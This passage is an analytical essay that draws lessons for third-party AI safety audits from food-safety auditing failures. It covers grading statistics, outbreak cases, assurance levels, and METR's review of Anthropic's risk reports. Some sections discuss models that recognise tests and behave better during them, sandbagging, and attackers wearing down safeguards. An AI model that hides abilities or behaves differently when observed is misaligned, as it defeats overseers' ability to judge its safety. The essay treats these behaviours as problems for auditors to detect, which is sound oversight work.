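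If each person who sees a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five people and 18% with twenty. But a developer with something to hide can give the same reasons for limiting access as an honest one, and an outsider can't easily tell them apart.

Auditors can examine evidence without being given a copy. An evaluator can run tests on the developer's own machines, so the weights never leave the building. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They note that companies already share secrets on controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems.

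They also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. This could save a lot of reading, but a summary the developer controls is no better than one of PCA's certificates. The auditor should choose or at least test the AI system that writes the summaries, and compare some of them with the originals. If 10% of the summaries left out something important, checking 20 at random would have an 88% chance of finding at least one omission. One trusted team member could do this on site in a few days.

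Companies will still refuse some requests. When financial auditors can't get enough evidence, they have to qualify their opinion or decline to give one, even if the client had a good reason for refusing. AI auditors should follow the same rule and give the board committee a list of everything they asked for and did not get, with the company's reasons, whatever the company later removes from the published version. The list would also let the committee see when a dozen refusals on security grounds all concern the same model, which would need explaining even if a single refusal would not.

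### When a model recognises the test

AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. This weakens the comparison with food in an important way. Once a food auditor has sent a sample to an independent laboratory, the plant's managers no longer control that evidence, and any bacteria in the sample won't behave differently because they are being tested. An AI evaluator, however, can get a misleading result even from a test that the developer had no chance to influence.

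When a model recognises that it is being tested, the results can mislead an auditor even if the developer is completely honest. The developer's own tests may have misled it in the same way, so it has no contrary evidence to withhold. Running more tests may not help much. Twenty samples of peanut paste are far more informative than one, but if a model recognises the tests, a thousand of them may all be wrong in the same direction.

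This is a further reason for auditors to ask for incident reports and records of ordinary use, including the company's own use. Developers will be reluctant to share those records because they contain private conversations and business secrets. But an auditor who settles for the right to run tests, because it is the easiest access to negotiate, can't find out whether the model behaves differently outside those tests.

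## Judging how much a passing result proves

Jensen Farms, the Peanut Corporation of America and Wright County Egg are famous because people got ill, so a defender of food auditing can fairly object that these cases were chosen because they were failures. *Audits and inspections are never enough* (Powell, Erdozain and colleagues, 2013), though critical of auditing, accepts part of this objection. It points out that auditors or inspectors visit most commercial food businesses, so a firm that causes an outbreak will probably have had some kind of audit beforehand.

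In the BRC records discussed earlier, 85% of American sites' grades were As. If those grades had nothing to do with safety, about 85 of every 100 sites that went on to cause outbreaks would still have held an A. To learn whether the grade is related to safety, we would have to compare the share of As among outbreak sites with the share among the rest. If only 60 of the 100 outbreak sites had held an A, the grade would be some evidence of safety, even though most of those sites had held one.

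*Beyond the Score* (Muse, 2025) names well-known food companies that had recent outbreaks, and most of them had audit scores that were acceptable or better. We would expect to find such companies whether audits were useless or worked moderately well, so the list is weak evidence that audits are useless. The cases do refute the claim that a top grade means a plant is safe, and they show how false passes happen.

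### What an A tells a buyer

Suppose that 5% of plants are unsafe, that 70% of unsafe plants get an A, and that 85% of all plants do. (The first two figures are invented.) Out of 1,000 plants, 50 are unsafe, and 35 of those hold an A. The chance that a plant with an A is unsafe is

0.05 × 0.70 / 0.85 = 4.1%

Before seeing the grade, a buyer should put the chance that a plant is unsafe at 5%. An A lowers that chance by less than one percentage point. A lower grade is more informative. It doubles the chance to 10%, because 15 of the 150 plants without an A are unsafe.

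A scheme owner who told auditors to give fewer As would make the grade look more impressive, but this would not help if the auditors were equally strict with safe and unsafe plants. The table compares four versions of the example.

| Unsafe plants that get an A | All plants that get an A | Chance that a plant with an A is unsafe | Chance that a plant without an A is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 5% | 5% |
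| 70% | 85% | 4.1% | 10% |
| 41% | 50% | 4.1% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 82.5% | 1.2% | 23% |

In the third row, auditors give far fewer As, but the risk that an A-graded plant is unsafe is still 4.1%. In the fourth, they give As to nearly as many plants as before but catch most of the unsafe ones, and the risk falls to 1.2%. An A is informative only if safe plants get it much more often than unsafe ones.

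A second audit of the same quality helps a little. If the two auditors' mistakes were independent, a plant with two As would have a 3.4% chance of being unsafe, but auditors who rely on the same records tend to make the same mistakes. The Peanut Corporation's second high score added almost no evidence of safety to the first, because neither auditing firm had seen a positive salmonella test.

Scheme owners could measure how often unsafe plants get an A. They could pick 200 A-graded plants at random, send in a team with swabs and several days to inspect, and publish how many were unsafe. The team would find about eight under the assumptions in the second row of the table, and two or three under those in the fourth.

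### Whether private audits predict safer food

Wang (2023), in *Essays on Food Safety Economics*, comes closest to such a check. American meat and poultry plants have government inspectors on site, who record whether each plant follows sanitary rules and take samples to test for dangerous bacteria. Wang matched these records with the plants' private ratings under SQF and BRC. Plants with better ratings followed the sanitary rules more closely but did not do better on the bacteria tests.

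So the private auditors were measuring something real, but not the bacteria that make people ill. This may be because salmonella often arrives on the animals, and a plant can keep its walls and paperwork in excellent order without removing it. Few tests come back positive, so a study like this can also miss a weak link between ratings and bacteria.

Wang also found that compliance gradually improved after the first audit at plants that joined SQF, but not at plants that joined BRC. Repeat audits had no significant effect under either scheme. These results offer modest support for the claim that certification makes a plant work harder at the start, but little for the claim that yearly audits sustain that effort.

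Finnish records show a small advantage for certified plants. *Comparison of official food control results in Finland* (Piira, Kosola and colleagues, 2021) compared 59 certified food plants with 51 uncertified ones of similar type and, where possible, similar size. Government inspectors gave the plants 14,356 marks over three years. In certified plants, 98.3% of the marks indicated no problem affecting food safety, compared with 98.0% in the others.

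That is about 15% fewer bad marks, which would be useful if certification caused it. Certified plants did significantly better on 15 of the 87 items inspected and significantly worse on two, which concerned workers' hygiene and general hygiene during production. With 87 comparisons, we would expect about four significant differences by chance. The gap was clearest among bakeries, but the certified bakeries were on average seven times larger, so size may explain some of that gap.

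The Netherlands, Belgium and Denmark allow certified plants to have fewer government inspections. Piira and colleagues concluded that a certificate alone does not justify this, and that inspectors should look at each plant's record.

### What restaurant inspections predict

Government inspections of restaurants have produced more evidence, some of it encouraging. *As clean as they look?*, by Fleetwood, Rahman and colleagues, compared hygiene scores in England, Wales and Northern Ireland with bacteria in food samples from the same premises. The abstract, as quoted in barfblog's *Make it mandatory*, reports an association between the two and stresses that trained inspectors had followed a rigorous and consistent procedure.

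Tennessee's inspectors were less consistent. Jones, Pavlin and colleagues (2004), in *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease*, examined 167,574 inspections scored out of 100. The 49 restaurants that health departments had linked to outbreaks averaged 81.2 at their last routine inspection, against 82.2 for all restaurants. But some inspectors gave an average score of 69 and others 92. Because inspectors differed that much, we can't conclude anything from a one-point difference between restaurants.

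Individual findings may predict outbreaks better than the total score. Restaurants scored above 90 in more than 9,000 inspections despite a violation that Tennessee classed as critical. The outbreak restaurants were more likely than others to have had recent citations for poor hygiene or badly stored toxic products, though Jones and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases. They also note that earlier studies conflict. Irwin and colleagues, for example, found in 1989 that inspection results in the Seattle area could predict outbreaks.

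Chicago applied a computer model to its records to decide which restaurants to inspect first. According to *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* (2026), a pilot found critical violations weeks earlier than the old schedule. But when Kannan and colleagues re-examined the model, they found that a restaurant's predicted risk depended most on which group of inspectors had last visited it, so the predictions partly reflected how strict those inspectors were.

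Signs of actual harm can be more useful than old scores. The same paper reports results for FINDER, a system that flags restaurants when people search the web for food poisoning symptoms after eating there. Inspectors found 52.3% of the flagged restaurants unsafe, compared with 22.7% in routine inspections. An AI auditor has a similar reason to read users' complaints and incident reports before choosing what to test.

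### Whether publishing grades reduces illness

New York City began making restaurants post letter grades in 2010. *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018) found that salmonella infections in the city then fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. By 2015 the city's rate had dropped from 15.9 to 10.7 cases per 100,000 people, while the rate in the rest of the state had dropped only from 12.9 to 11.7.

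This is one of the best results for food grading, and it measures illness rather than cleanliness. But the city also changed how often it inspected, raised the risk of fines and offered more training, so the letter grades may not have caused the drop in infections. Infections also fell almost as fast in the suburban counties. Firestone and Hedberg suggest that suburban commuters benefited from cleaner restaurants in the city. Something else may also have been improving across the region.

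Kim, Edmundson and Hedberg (2024), in *Foodborne Illness Complaint Systems Detect, and Restaurant Inspection Programs Prevent*, surveyed local health agencies and analysed the 70 that collected illness complaints. Agencies that used letter grades reported 93% fewer restaurant outbreaks than those that didn't, while agencies that used numerical scores reported almost three times as many. The researchers think customers understand letters more easily. Even if they do, it is unlikely that letters prevent nearly all outbreaks and numbers triple them. With so few agencies, a handful of unusual ones could produce both results.

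Agencies with a central database of complaints reported twice as many outbreaks as agencies without one, presumably because they noticed more of them. An AI developer with good monitoring may likewise report more incidents than a careless one, so a reader who only counts incidents would wrongly conclude that the careless developer is safer.

Ho and colleagues reject the reported fall in hospital admissions in Los Angeles, while Jin and Leslie stand by it. Together, these studies support using a bad result as a warning and a specific finding as a reason to act, but they give little support to treating a good overall grade as proof of safety.

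### The critique of 2013 and what followed

When Powell and colleagues reviewed food auditing in 2013, no study had tested whether audit scores were related to outbreaks. The closest evidence they cite is a ten-year study of American railways, which found that high audit scores were partly associated with legal compliance but not necessarily with better safety. Wang found much the same in meat plants a decade later.

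They argue that an audit shows a plant only at the time of the visit, that it can be no better than its standard, its checklist and the person carrying it out, and that buyers often mistake it for a full check of the product. They recommend adding bacterial tests, buyers' own audits, surprise visits and staff who know enough to interpret the results.

Their account of Maple Leaf Foods shows why the last of these matters. In 2008 listeria in the Canadian company's deli meat killed 22 people. Government inspectors had given the plant satisfactory marks, its managers kept the required records, and its staff ran more than 3,000 tests of the building and equipment every year. Some of those tests found listeria in the months before the outbreak, but nobody recognised the pattern. An auditor who only counted the tests would have thought well of the plant. Someone commissioning an AI audit should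 ask what the developer did about its last ten worrying results, as well as how many tests it runs.

Powell and colleagues put most of their hope in "food safety culture", meaning shared values that keep staff careful when no auditor is there. They write that the companies in their outbreak cases clearly lacked it. This argument has the same weakness as the lists of failed audits, because they did not look for equally poor cultures at companies without outbreaks. Culture may well matter, but any company's culture looks bad after an outbreak.

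Since then, regulators have looked more closely at private standards than at the audits. In a voluntary pilot, the FDA found that several standards, including versions of BRC and SQF with extra modules, were in line with its own rules. It added that it was not endorsing audits carried out under those standards.

Muse, a long-serving auditor, thinks the audits are now done for show. At a deli meat plant, Muse found a monitoring programme that did not mention listeria. Muse also says managers at certification bodies press auditors to soften or remove findings that contradict an earlier audit, because inconsistency causes trouble with the accreditation body. This is one person's experience, without figures, but it would explain how a false pass could go uncorrected through several annual audits.

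### Shading results near a threshold

An inspector who takes no money from a restaurant may still be reluctant to deny it an A. Los Angeles County inspectors start at 100 and deduct points for each violation. A score of 90 or more earns an A, and the public sees only the letter. Makofske (2025) reports in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?* that a suspicious number of restaurants have long scored exactly 90.

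Most violations carry a fixed deduction, but for some the inspector chooses whether to deduct two points or four, depending on how serious the lapse is. In 2017 the county tried to make serious lapses count for more. *Changes to the Retail Food Facility Grading System* (Los Angeles County Department of Public Health, 2016) prescribes a further three-point deduction when an inspector finds two or more major violations in a routine inspection.

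Suppose a restaurant has already lost two points and the inspector then finds two serious lapses worth four points each. The restaurant would have scored 90 and kept its A under the old rule, but under the new one it scores 87 and gets a B. If the inspector marks one of the lapses as the milder kind, though, the restaurant scores 92 and keeps its A.

The new rule was meant to punish serious violations, but it led inspectors to record fewer of them. Makofske compared inspections where the rule put the letter grade at stake with similar ones where it did not. Inspectors became 46% more likely to choose the milder deduction when the grade was at stake.

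The inspectors who shaded grades most often seem to have been stricter than their colleagues in general, not lazier. Those who ignored the grade often gave the milder deduction anyway. A department that dismissed everyone who shaded a grade might therefore lose some of its better inspectors. Publishing the score and the individual violations alongside the letter would be safer, because less would depend on a single point.

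AI developers' safety policies also have thresholds, and usually require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, which can delay a release. Suppose the threshold is success on half of 100 hacking tasks, and the model succeeds on 51. If a reviewer decided that two of the successes were only partial, the model would fall below the threshold. Reviewers should therefore mark each attempt without knowing how close the total is to the threshold. The report should also give the score of 51 and its margin of error, about ten points either way, instead of saying only that the model reached the threshold.

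### What a thousand clean tests prove

AI evaluators often report that a model passed every test. The result sounds conclusive, but there is a limit to what it can show. If a model fails a proportion *p* of the time, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If the true failure rate *p* were about 0.3%, all 1,000 tests would pass about 5% of the time. At any higher rate, a clean run would be less likely, so statisticians call 0.3% the 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the number of tests gives a quick estimate of this bound.

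The clean run can't rule out a failure rate as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. The model's actual failure rate may be lower, but an evaluator would need about three million clean tests to bring the bound down to one failure in a million uses.

The bound also depends on assumptions that AI tests often break. One is that the tests are independent. If an evaluator writes 50 requests and rewords each of them 20 times, but the model treats the rewordings alike, the 1,000 tests count as only 50 and the bound rises to about 6%. Another is that the evaluator recognises every failure. If the person or program marking the answers misses half the failures, the bound doubles to 0.6%.

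The hardest assumption to meet is that the tests resemble real use. Kitchen staff sometimes clean up for food inspectors, and a model that detects a test may also behave better during it. Even if it doesn't, customers will use the model in languages, combinations and long conversations that no tester thought of.

Attackers are a special case because they don't use the model at random. If each new attempt to get past a safeguard had a 0.3% chance of success, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. So a safeguard can pass 1,000 tests and still fail against one persistent attacker. For deliberate misuse, an evaluator should report how much skill and time the testers needed to break the safeguard, or how much they used without breaking it.

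### When testers find no dangerous ability

One success is enough to show that a model can do a task, but a model can fail for reasons other than inability. The testers may have prompted the model badly, given it too little time, or left out a tool that a criminal would have. Its safeguards may have made it refuse a task it could do if someone removed them. It may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

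Rare successes are easy to miss as well. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has an 82% chance of failing ten times in a row. A 2% success rate may be enough for a hacker, because a program written to break into a system either works or doesn't, and the hacker can keep trying until one does.

Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to try hard to bring out a model's full abilities, and to test versions without the usual safeguards to see the worst case. They also want the developer to agree not to look at the test questions or train on them. Otherwise, a later model could pass because it had seen the answers.

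Food laboratories add known bacteria to a sample to check that their test can find them. Researchers could check AI evaluators in a similar way by training a model to hide an ability, giving it to the evaluators along with several ordinary models, and seeing whether they notice. If the evaluators found the hidden ability in nine of ten such models, their failure to find one in a developer's model would be much stronger evidence that the model has none. It would still not be proof, because a model that hides an ability without being trained to might do so differently.

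### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed the four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At each higher level, the auditor sees more, stays longer and has to assume less.

| Level | Typical evidence | What the auditor could claim | What the auditor must still assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months of tests on one system, with some internal documents and interviews | We found no sign of this dangerous ability in our tests | The company's statements are true |
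| 2, moderate | Months of work, with internal records, interviews across the company and repeats of its own tests | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its release rules for this model | The parts we sampled are typical, and nobody is actively deceiving us |
| 3, high | Several years of monitoring, with full access to models, records and staff | The company has carried out no secret training above an agreed size | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
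| 4, very high | Constant checks by several independent teams, down to the computer chips | The company has kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | Nobody has invented a way to cheat that the designers did not foresee |

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million a year for levels 3 and 4. In January they expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of 2026. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. They suggest that countries might one day need level 4 to check that the United States and China were keeping an agreement on AI safety.

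The levels improve on a single word such as "superior" because they tie each claim to the evidence behind it. But readers could easily mistake them for safety grades. A level describes how sure the auditor is, so an auditor could conclude at level 3 that a developer's safeguards are terrible. A company that advertises a "level 2 audit" without the conclusion tells its customers only how thorough the audit was.

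A higher level would not have fixed every food audit either. Levels 3 and 4 are meant for problems like the Peanut Corporation's deception, but the auditor of Jensen Farms needed better rules rather than deeper access.

The levels, which rank audits by time, access and method, are also untested. It is reasonable to expect audits at higher levels to uncover more problems, but the five-star food certifiers described earlier had better procedures and gave no fewer As. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring audit quality partly by whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. That would expose careless work, but auditors can agree and all be wrong, as they would be if each copied the previous report in the way Muse describes. A better test would be to plant faults in a system, give it to teams working at levels 1 and 2, and count how many faults each team finds.

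### What the report must state

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to set out its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. A reader who has to rely on an AI audit needs at least the following, preferably on the first page:

- **Version.** The exact model, its safeguards and the tools it could use. The auditor should say how they confirmed that customers get the same version.
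- **Date.** When the tests and interviews took place, not just when the report came out.
- **Access.** What the auditor could see and whom they could question, what they asked for and did not get, and which facts they took on the company's word.
- **Exclusions.** The models, dangers and parts of the company that the auditor did not examine, with the reason for each.
- **Confidence.** The assurance level of each main conclusion, the number of tests and failures, and what the auditor did to bring out hidden abilities. The auditor should have written down what would count as a failure before seeing any results.
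- **Expiry.** A date after which nobody should rely on the findings, and the changes that would end them sooner.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company has good reasons to publish only a summary, the auditor should confirm in writing that the summary is fair. The summary should include all six items, because most readers will read only the summary.

An evaluator can state a result and its limits in a few sentences, as in this invented example: "From 1 to 19 February we made 1,000 varied attempts to get version 4.1 to help with a cyberattack, and all of them failed. If real attempts resemble ours, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% would succeed. This is a level 1 finding. We did not examine the version that the company's own staff use, and the company refused to give us its training records. The finding expires on 19 August, or as soon as the company retrains the model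 or gives it new tools."

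## Acting on what the audit finds

An audit makes food safer only if someone fixes what the auditor found or stops selling the food. An auditor gave an Iowa egg producer the top rating in 2010, but the rating did not cover the barns where the danger was. Inspectors recorded problems at a Virginia meat plant for two years, and the plant kept running until people died in 2024.

### A "superior" rating for an egg producer

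In June 2010 AIB International, the firm that had rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior", gave the same rating to Wright County Egg. House investigators later found that the egg company's own records listed 426 positive salmonella results from 2008 to 2010. Of these, 73 were potentially *Salmonella* Enteritidis, a type that can infect a hen and get inside her eggs before she lays them.

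In August 2010, two Iowa producers, Wright County Egg and Hillandale Farms, recalled more than 500 million eggs. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *USDA Controls Over Shell Egg Inspections* (2022) cites more than 1,900 reported illnesses. AVMA's *Egg executives exhaust appeals over prison sentences* (2017) puts the number of people who fell ill in the tens of thousands.

AIB defended itself by saying it had examined only a small part of the business. According to World Grain, AIB had inspected three of the company's six plants for grading and sorting eggs, and had not been hired to inspect the hen barns or the feed mill. Its auditor did ask about bacterial tests, and AIB told Meat+Poultry that he had confirmed they complied with US Department of Agriculture (USDA) regulations. But a firm could comply with the rules of the time even if its tests kept coming back positive.

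FDA inspectors went into the barns after the outbreak. Marler's *Wright County Egg's First ever 483 Inspection Report* describes manure four to eight feet deep under the hens in some barns, where it had pushed open the outside doors. The Associated Press (2010) reported that manure was seeping through the foundations in 13 places. It also noted that the FDA had traditionally inspected egg farms only after something went wrong.

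Other outsiders had looked at parts of the company that year. Wright County Egg (2010) told Congress that neither a private auditor in March nor the FDA in May had found major deficiencies at its feed mill. USDA staff graded its eggs, and more than 230 million of the recalled eggs were in cartons with the USDA grade mark. That mark describes an egg's quality, such as the state of its shell, and doesn't mean anyone has checked for salmonella.

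Most of the company's positive results came from swabs of barns and equipment, so they didn't prove that any egg was contaminated. They were a good reason to test the eggs, but no federal rule required that until an FDA rule took effect in July 2010. Under that rule, a large producer that finds *Salmonella* Enteritidis in a barn must either test 1,000 eggs from it four times, two weeks apart, or send the eggs for treatment that kills the bacteria. The rule came too late for this outbreak, but it is a good model because the producer knows before testing what it must do if the result is positive.

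In 2014 the company, called Quality Egg in the court papers, pleaded guilty to selling contaminated eggs, putting false dates on eggs and bribing a USDA inspector. According to the Justice Department, its employees gave the inspector cash at least twice in 2010 to get him to release eggs he had held back for poor quality.

The company paid a fine of $6.79 million. Its owner, Jack DeCoster, and his son Peter each got three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. In 2017 the Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal. The Portland Press Herald reported that investigators argued both men had known about the salmonella risk before the outbreak. Prosecutors didn't have to prove this, because the DeCosters pleaded guilty to an offence that holds managers responsible for unsafe food whether or not they knew about it.

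### The 69 records at Boar's Head

The listeria outbreak linked to the deli meat company Boar's Head killed 10 people and made dozens more ill between May and November 2024. *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025), published by FSIS, the part of the USDA that inspects meat, links the outbreak to liverwurst from a plant in Jarratt, Virginia. State inspectors checked the plant on the USDA's behalf. The published records come from these government inspections, so the case is not evidence about private auditors.

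The inspectors did notice the problems. They wrote 69 noncompliance records in the year to early August 2024, according to ABC News' *Boar's Head plant linked to deadly outbreak broke food safety rules*. They described liquid dripping from ceilings, and meat and fat left on walls and equipment. Meat+Poultry reports that other records show violations as early as 2022. That autumn the plant also had a federal food safety assessment lasting several days, which the USDA had not released when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) asked about it.

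Boar's Head said its staff had "immediately remediated" whatever the inspectors reported. That may be true of each individual record. If a worker wipes a dripping ceiling, the inspector can close the record, and the ceiling can drip again the next week. Someone needed to read the 69 records together and ask why the plant kept getting new ones.

The USDA can stop a meat plant from operating by suspending inspection, but it did so only after Maryland's health department found listeria in a sample of the company's products. FSIS has since said it will improve its sampling, its training and its oversight of plants staffed by state inspectors.

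Fortune (2025) describes records of similar problems at three Boar's Head factories besides Jarratt, including green mould in 2022 and "unidentified slime" in 2023, though a fourth, in Michigan, had no such history. A serious finding at one plant is a reason to check the company's other plants. Likewise, an AI developer that finds a dangerous fault in one model should check other models it trained the same way.

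### Who learns what a food auditor found

A private food audit report normally stays with the supplier, its certification body and the scheme owner, though a large supermarket can insist on seeing it. The public can't see the list of faults, and an auditor who publishes it without permission will probably be in breach of contract.

Suppliers are supposed to tell their certifiers about new dangers. BRCGS requires a certified site to report a recall to its certifier within three working days, and SQF allows 24 hours. The certifier can then suspend or withdraw the certificate, but by then the food is already on sale.

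Under the FDA's accredited third-party programme for foreign food firms, an auditor who discovers a condition that could cause or contribute to a serious risk to public health must notify the FDA immediately. This applies even to a consultative audit, which a firm orders for its own information and can't use to get a certificate. For a regulatory audit, which can lead to a certificate, the certification body must also send the full report to its accreditation body and the FDA within 45 days. A certification body that withdraws a certificate must tell the FDA at once.

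The FDA can also remove a certification body's accreditation if food from a plant the body certified causes a serious outbreak. The body can keep its accreditation if an FDA investigation shows that it followed the rules. The threat of losing accreditation gives it a reason, which ordinary food certifiers don't have, to act on bad findings.

While the FDA was writing these rules, food companies objected that firms would avoid audits that could get them reported. This is a serious objection to a voluntary programme, because a firm that suspects it has a problem can hire an ordinary auditor instead, and the FDA will hear nothing. So a duty to warn works best when firms can't choose an audit without one. AI developers could choose such an audit under the White House accord, which lets them set the terms.

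### Suing the auditor

People who fell ill from Jensen Farms' cantaloupes, and the families of those who died, sued the farm's auditor, Primus, as well as the companies that grew and sold the melons. The Jensen brothers also sued Primus and passed their claims on to the victims. Primus argued that it owed no duty to people it had no contract with. The victims argued that the whole purpose of a food safety audit is to protect the people who eat the food.

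Judges in different states disagreed about whether such a claim could go ahead. In 2015 the parties settled on confidential terms, so no jury decided whether the audit was negligent and no appeals court ruled on what an auditor owes the public. The lawsuits showed that a food auditor can face expensive claims from strangers, but they didn't establish how careful an auditor has to be.

Even where a court accepts that an auditor has a duty, victims must show that a better audit would have prevented their illness. At Jensen Farms, they would have needed to show that a lower score would have made the farm change its washing line or made the retailers stop buying. That is hard to prove, because many buyers had paid little attention to anything but the pass.

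Liability may also be too weak to change how auditors work. Suppose Primus, which does 15,000 audits a year, had to pay a $15 million settlement every five years (an invented figure). That would add $200 to the cost of each audit. Nestlé's full-day audits cost about $800 more than AIB's standard one. An auditing firm would therefore save money by buying liability insurance instead of spending longer in each plant, unless its insurer charged careless auditors more.

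An AI evaluator with a few dozen non-profit staff can't pay for a catastrophe, and the threat of unlimited claims might lead it to stop auditing or fill its reports with disclaimers. It makes more sense to hold evaluators liable when they knowingly or recklessly report something false, and to protect them when they honestly miss a danger or warn about one that turns out not to exist. The developer should remain liable for the harm its model causes, whatever the evaluator concluded.

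### Who can stop an AI model

Under the accord, an adverse finding goes to the company's own board committee, but the signatories did not promise to delay a release in response. In practice, the chief executive and the board decide whether to delay. An evaluator can refuse to give a favourable conclusion and, if its contract allows, say publicly that it refused.

Governments have more power to act on audit findings in Europe than in America. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine it for refusing. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But a developer may not have to report an auditor's warning that an incident is likely, because the warning is not itself an incident.

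Some companies have set up other bodies that could act. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints directors to the board, can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports. This power is useful only if the Trust is prepared to use it before something goes wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Trust had not asked for a review of the August report, and says he would at least ask for one next time.

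Stopping the release of a model also differs from stopping a shipment of eggs. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it within minutes, much faster than a shop can clear its shelves. But once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't recall them, so the auditor's finding has to come before release. Because a company can keep using a model it hasn't released, an order to stop should also cover internal use.

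### METR's disagreement with Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research led to a public disagreement with the company. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this speedup because faster research could produce dangerous models before anyone knows how to control them.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the effect as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR also read, the company's best estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions.

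The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two. But a reader would reasonably have concluded that the company was safely below a factor of two, when its own staff thought it might already have exceeded that. Auditors should therefore compare a company's public statements with its internal ones, as well as checking that each statement is true.

METR's own estimate was also uncertain. METR relied on internal data and about fifteen interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Growth in benchmark scores gave an estimate of 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

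METR agreed that the risk was low, so the dispute was only about the warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote in reply that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

An earlier disagreement had led to a correction. METR (2026) reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted that conclusion because of other evidence, but found the report's own evidence inadequate. A staff survey was too small and badly worded, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence.

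Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR wrote an updated review to match. METR published both reviews and told readers to rely on the original. Other auditors should do the same, because when a company fixes its report after seeing the auditor's draft, readers who see only the final version can't tell that the auditor found anything wrong.

### The case for and against redaction

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about redactions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk, tell readers about the redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

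Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This argument is stronger here than in most audits, because METR was studying what makes AI research faster, and its evidence might show Anthropic's competitors how to speed up too. Publishing it could worsen the danger METR was measuring.

Evaluators also get deeper access because they agree to keep secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it shows that material to evaluators, who share their reasoned conclusions. Evaluators can also judge whether redactions are reasonable, as METR (2025) did when it reviewed Anthropic's work on sabotage by AI models and found the redactions justified on balance.

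METR gave no such endorsement this time, and Brinsa reports that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Other experts could have helped most with that kind of evidence.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives three reasons to publish as much of this evidence as possible. Developers need details of one another's safety practices to copy them, and mostly learn them from public documents. Scientists outside the companies can bring a different view and have less to gain from moving fast. Readers who see the evidence can also judge the evaluator, which makes it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra works with METR but was giving her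 own views, and she accepts that some redactions are unavoidable.

Her first reason is in direct tension with Anthropic's argument, since both assume that competitors will learn from what an auditor publishes. That is good if they learn how to catch a model that misbehaves, but it may not be if they learn how to train models faster. METR's assessment contained a lot of information about how to train models faster. An audit of safeguards would contain more about catching misbehavior, so a developer shouldn't expect to redact as much of it.

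The developer's mixed motives are harder to deal with. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, discussed the redactions in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter of 4 December 2026 to a British parliamentary committee. White called the redacted information "highly commercially sensitive" and said it was likely to accelerate other developers. Outsiders can't tell which passages Anthropic removed to protect the public and which to protect its profits. White refused to give the committee the full report but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

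The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked again the same day, this time for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepts there is a case for keeping the material from the public, but argues that this doesn't justify withholding it from a committee whose job is to examine the risks. Byrne has the better argument, because the harm White describes comes from competitors reading the evidence, and a confidential reader need not pass it on. Anthropic could fairly worry that a committee of politicians might leak the report, but it could let a few members read it in a secure room, or let the UK AI Security Institute read it for them and confirm that METR's conclusions follow from the evidence.

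An audit contract could settle most of this in advance. The developer should give a reason for each redaction, and a third party should check those reasons against the full version. The auditor should be able to replace a secret figure with a range instead of removing it. Commercial redactions should expire after about a year, because few secrets in AI stay valuable for much longer. No redaction should cover the auditor's conclusion, its confidence in that conclusion, or the fact that it disagrees with the developer.

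### A procedure for adverse findings

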